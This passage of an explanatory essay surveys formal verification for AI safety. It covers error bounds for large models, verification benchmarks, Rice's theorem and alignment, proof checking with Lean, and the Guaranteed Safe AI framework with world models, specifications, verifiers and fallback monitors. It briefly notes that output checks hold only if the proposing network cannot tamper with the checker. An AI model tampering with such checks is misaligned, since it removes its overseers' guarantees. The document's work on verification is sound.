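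*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using the method to test explanations, because a short, tight proof requires an accurate account of the mechanism. If the account is mistaken, the proof is still valid but its bound is loose.

Attempts at larger models have so far given up part of the guarantee. *BlockCert* (2025) approximates the blocks of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and limits the total error. If the approximation of block $i$ is off by at most $\varepsilon_i$, and block $j$ can magnify a difference by at most a factor $L_j$, the output is off by at most

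$$\sum_i \varepsilon_i \prod_{j>i} L_j.$$

If each of a model's 22 blocks could double a difference, an error in the first block could grow by a factor of about two million. The theorem has a machine-checked proof, but the values of $\varepsilon_i$ come from recorded inputs, so *BlockCert* disclaims any formal guarantee for all inputs.

Other work keeps its proofs strict by making narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves statements about single attention heads for sets of inputs near a given sentence. In BERT-tiny, a very small language model, the method could distinguish two heads when the set was shaped around actual paraphrases, but not when it contained all small changes. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) gives guarantees that hold for text of any length, but only for some recurrent networks.

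### The cost of a proof and the lack of a statement to prove

A proof may be out of reach because it would take too much computation, or because nobody has stated formally what to prove. Finding the largest of ten numbers is a fully specified task, but if each number can take 64 values, there are $64^{10} \approx 10^{18}$ possible lists, too many to check one by one. Language models have far more possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a method which only observes a model's outputs may have to try every possible text. Better verifiers and a better understanding of networks can reduce the computation needed.

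Neither would help an engineer prove that a car brakes for every pedestrian, because nobody can mathematically define the set of images that show a pedestrian. Two of the competition's benchmarks work around this problem.

In one set of problems, a generator network produces camera images from the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The task is to prove that the estimate is about right for every setting of the five numbers within small ranges. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 problems. A proof covers every image the generator can produce from those ranges, but real scenes may look different.

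The other benchmark uses small classifiers that could screen messages to a chatbot, for example to detect when a user asks whether it is human. Its designers generated paraphrases of each sentence, converted them to lists of 30 numbers and took the smallest box containing them all. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and refuting 662. But a new paraphrase can fall outside the box, so the classifier can fail on it despite a proof. Some points inside the box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may be harmless.

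### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some researchers argue that Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs compute, makes alignment unverifiable in principle. Under the theorem, if some programs have a certain behaviour and others do not, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that behaviour. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes this argument in a broader case.

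No checker can decide for every program whether it is aligned. Suppose one could. For any program $M$ and input $w$, we could write a new program that first runs $M$ on $w$ and then, if that run finishes, behaves exactly like some aligned program. If the run never finishes, the new program produces nothing, which we can count as not aligned. We could therefore use the checker to decide whether $M$ halts on $w$, but Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for all programs.

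The theorem rules out a single checker that is right about every program. As *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) notes, it does not rule out deciding the question for a particular case. A checker may also answer "don't know", and engineers can refuse to use any system that gets this answer.

Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to a single pass through a fixed network. The pass always ends after a set number of steps, and computer arithmetic allows only finitely many inputs of a given size. If a program can check a property on each input, it could in principle settle the question by testing them all, but this would take too much computation. An agent that can write and run its own programs indefinitely is closer to the case Rice considered, but developers can limit its running time.

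Melo and colleagues propose requiring that systems always halt. They conclude that the architecture should guarantee alignment, instead of people trying to establish it afterwards for an arbitrary model. The theorem therefore supports designing systems to be verifiable more than it supports giving up on verification.

### Checking the output instead of the network

For some tasks, we can check the network's output instead of proving anything about the network. A proof checker, for example, examines each step of a mathematical proof and accepts the proof only if every step is valid. This guarantee does not depend on the network's number of parameters, which solution training found, or the network's goals, as long as the network cannot tamper with the checker.

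Lean is the most widely used checker for this purpose. It relies on a small trusted core, and other programs can check its proofs independently (de Moura, *Lean*, 2026). According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean reduces the need for mathematicians to check one another's work repeatedly by hand.

AI developers now use Lean to check their models' results. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that each solution came with a Lean certificate and that the ten together cost about \$2,000 in computation.

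A checker establishes that the formal statement is true, but someone still has to make sure it is the intended one. In Lean, for example, $3-5$ equals 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different there. The risk is greater when a model also writes the formal statement, as in the system that Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes. Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the whole proof.

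Engineers can check some actions in a similar way. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs $20^2/(2\times5) = 40$ metres to stop. A short program can reject any plan that would leave less than this distance to an obstacle, however large the network that proposed it. But on ice, where the car might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it would need 200 metres. The check therefore depends on facts about the world, such as how well the car can brake, while a check on a mathematical proof does not.

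### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building such checks for AI systems in general from three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system or its output meets the specification according to the world model. In the braking example, the world model is the assumed braking power, the specification is the rule against hitting obstacles, and the verifier is the calculation of the stopping distance.

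The paper ranks versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Formal rules, written by people, that cover safety comprehensively |
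| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

The network that proposes actions can remain a black box. This is an advantage over proofs about parameters, because the world may be simpler to describe than a good policy. The rules of chess, for instance, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan with a proof of safety over $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

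$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, this is 99% after 10,000 steps but only 37% after a million. A car that makes ten decisions a second reaches a million steps in about 28 hours, so a guarantee over long periods needs an extremely accurate model or regular checks that the model still holds.

One proposal for human behaviour is that the model should list everything a person might do instead of predicting one action, so that the proof must cover every possibility. This is safe, but a self-driving car whose model includes the possibility that any pedestrian will step into the road at any moment may find no acceptable plan in a busy street.

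They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This reply is weaker, because a system could succeed by adjusting its plans as it goes, without a model that people could inspect or use in a proof. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit so that regulators and others can challenge them.

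Another objection is that people cannot write the specification, since "harm" is as hard to define formally as any other human value. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is difficult but note that most other approaches also need a formal objective. They recommend starting with narrow specifications, for example by proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. Even these require empirical knowledge, since the laws of physics alone do not determine whether a molecule is toxic to people.

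The world model may also omit the relevant failure. Attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. The proposal therefore includes monitors that check for signs that the world model is wrong and, if they find any, hand control to a trusted backup.

Since 2024 the clearest progress has been in finding proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would take over much of this specialised work, and recent mathematical results suggest that it can, at least once someone has stated the problem formally.

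World models have advanced less. The 2026 competition included a small example of the whole approach. Its world model was a neural network trained to imitate the motion of a drone in two dimensions, and the specification required the controller to keep the drone stable within a certain region. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 problems, proving 68 and refuting 12. The network had only 275 parameters and six inputs. The proofs apply to the imitation, so they hold for a real drone only if someone can also bound the difference between the two.

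*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that learned world models with a measurable error could fill this gap, but presents a complete system of this kind as a research goal. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that even a world model that predicts accurately can lead to unsafe decisions, through errors in observation, memory, planning or later updates.
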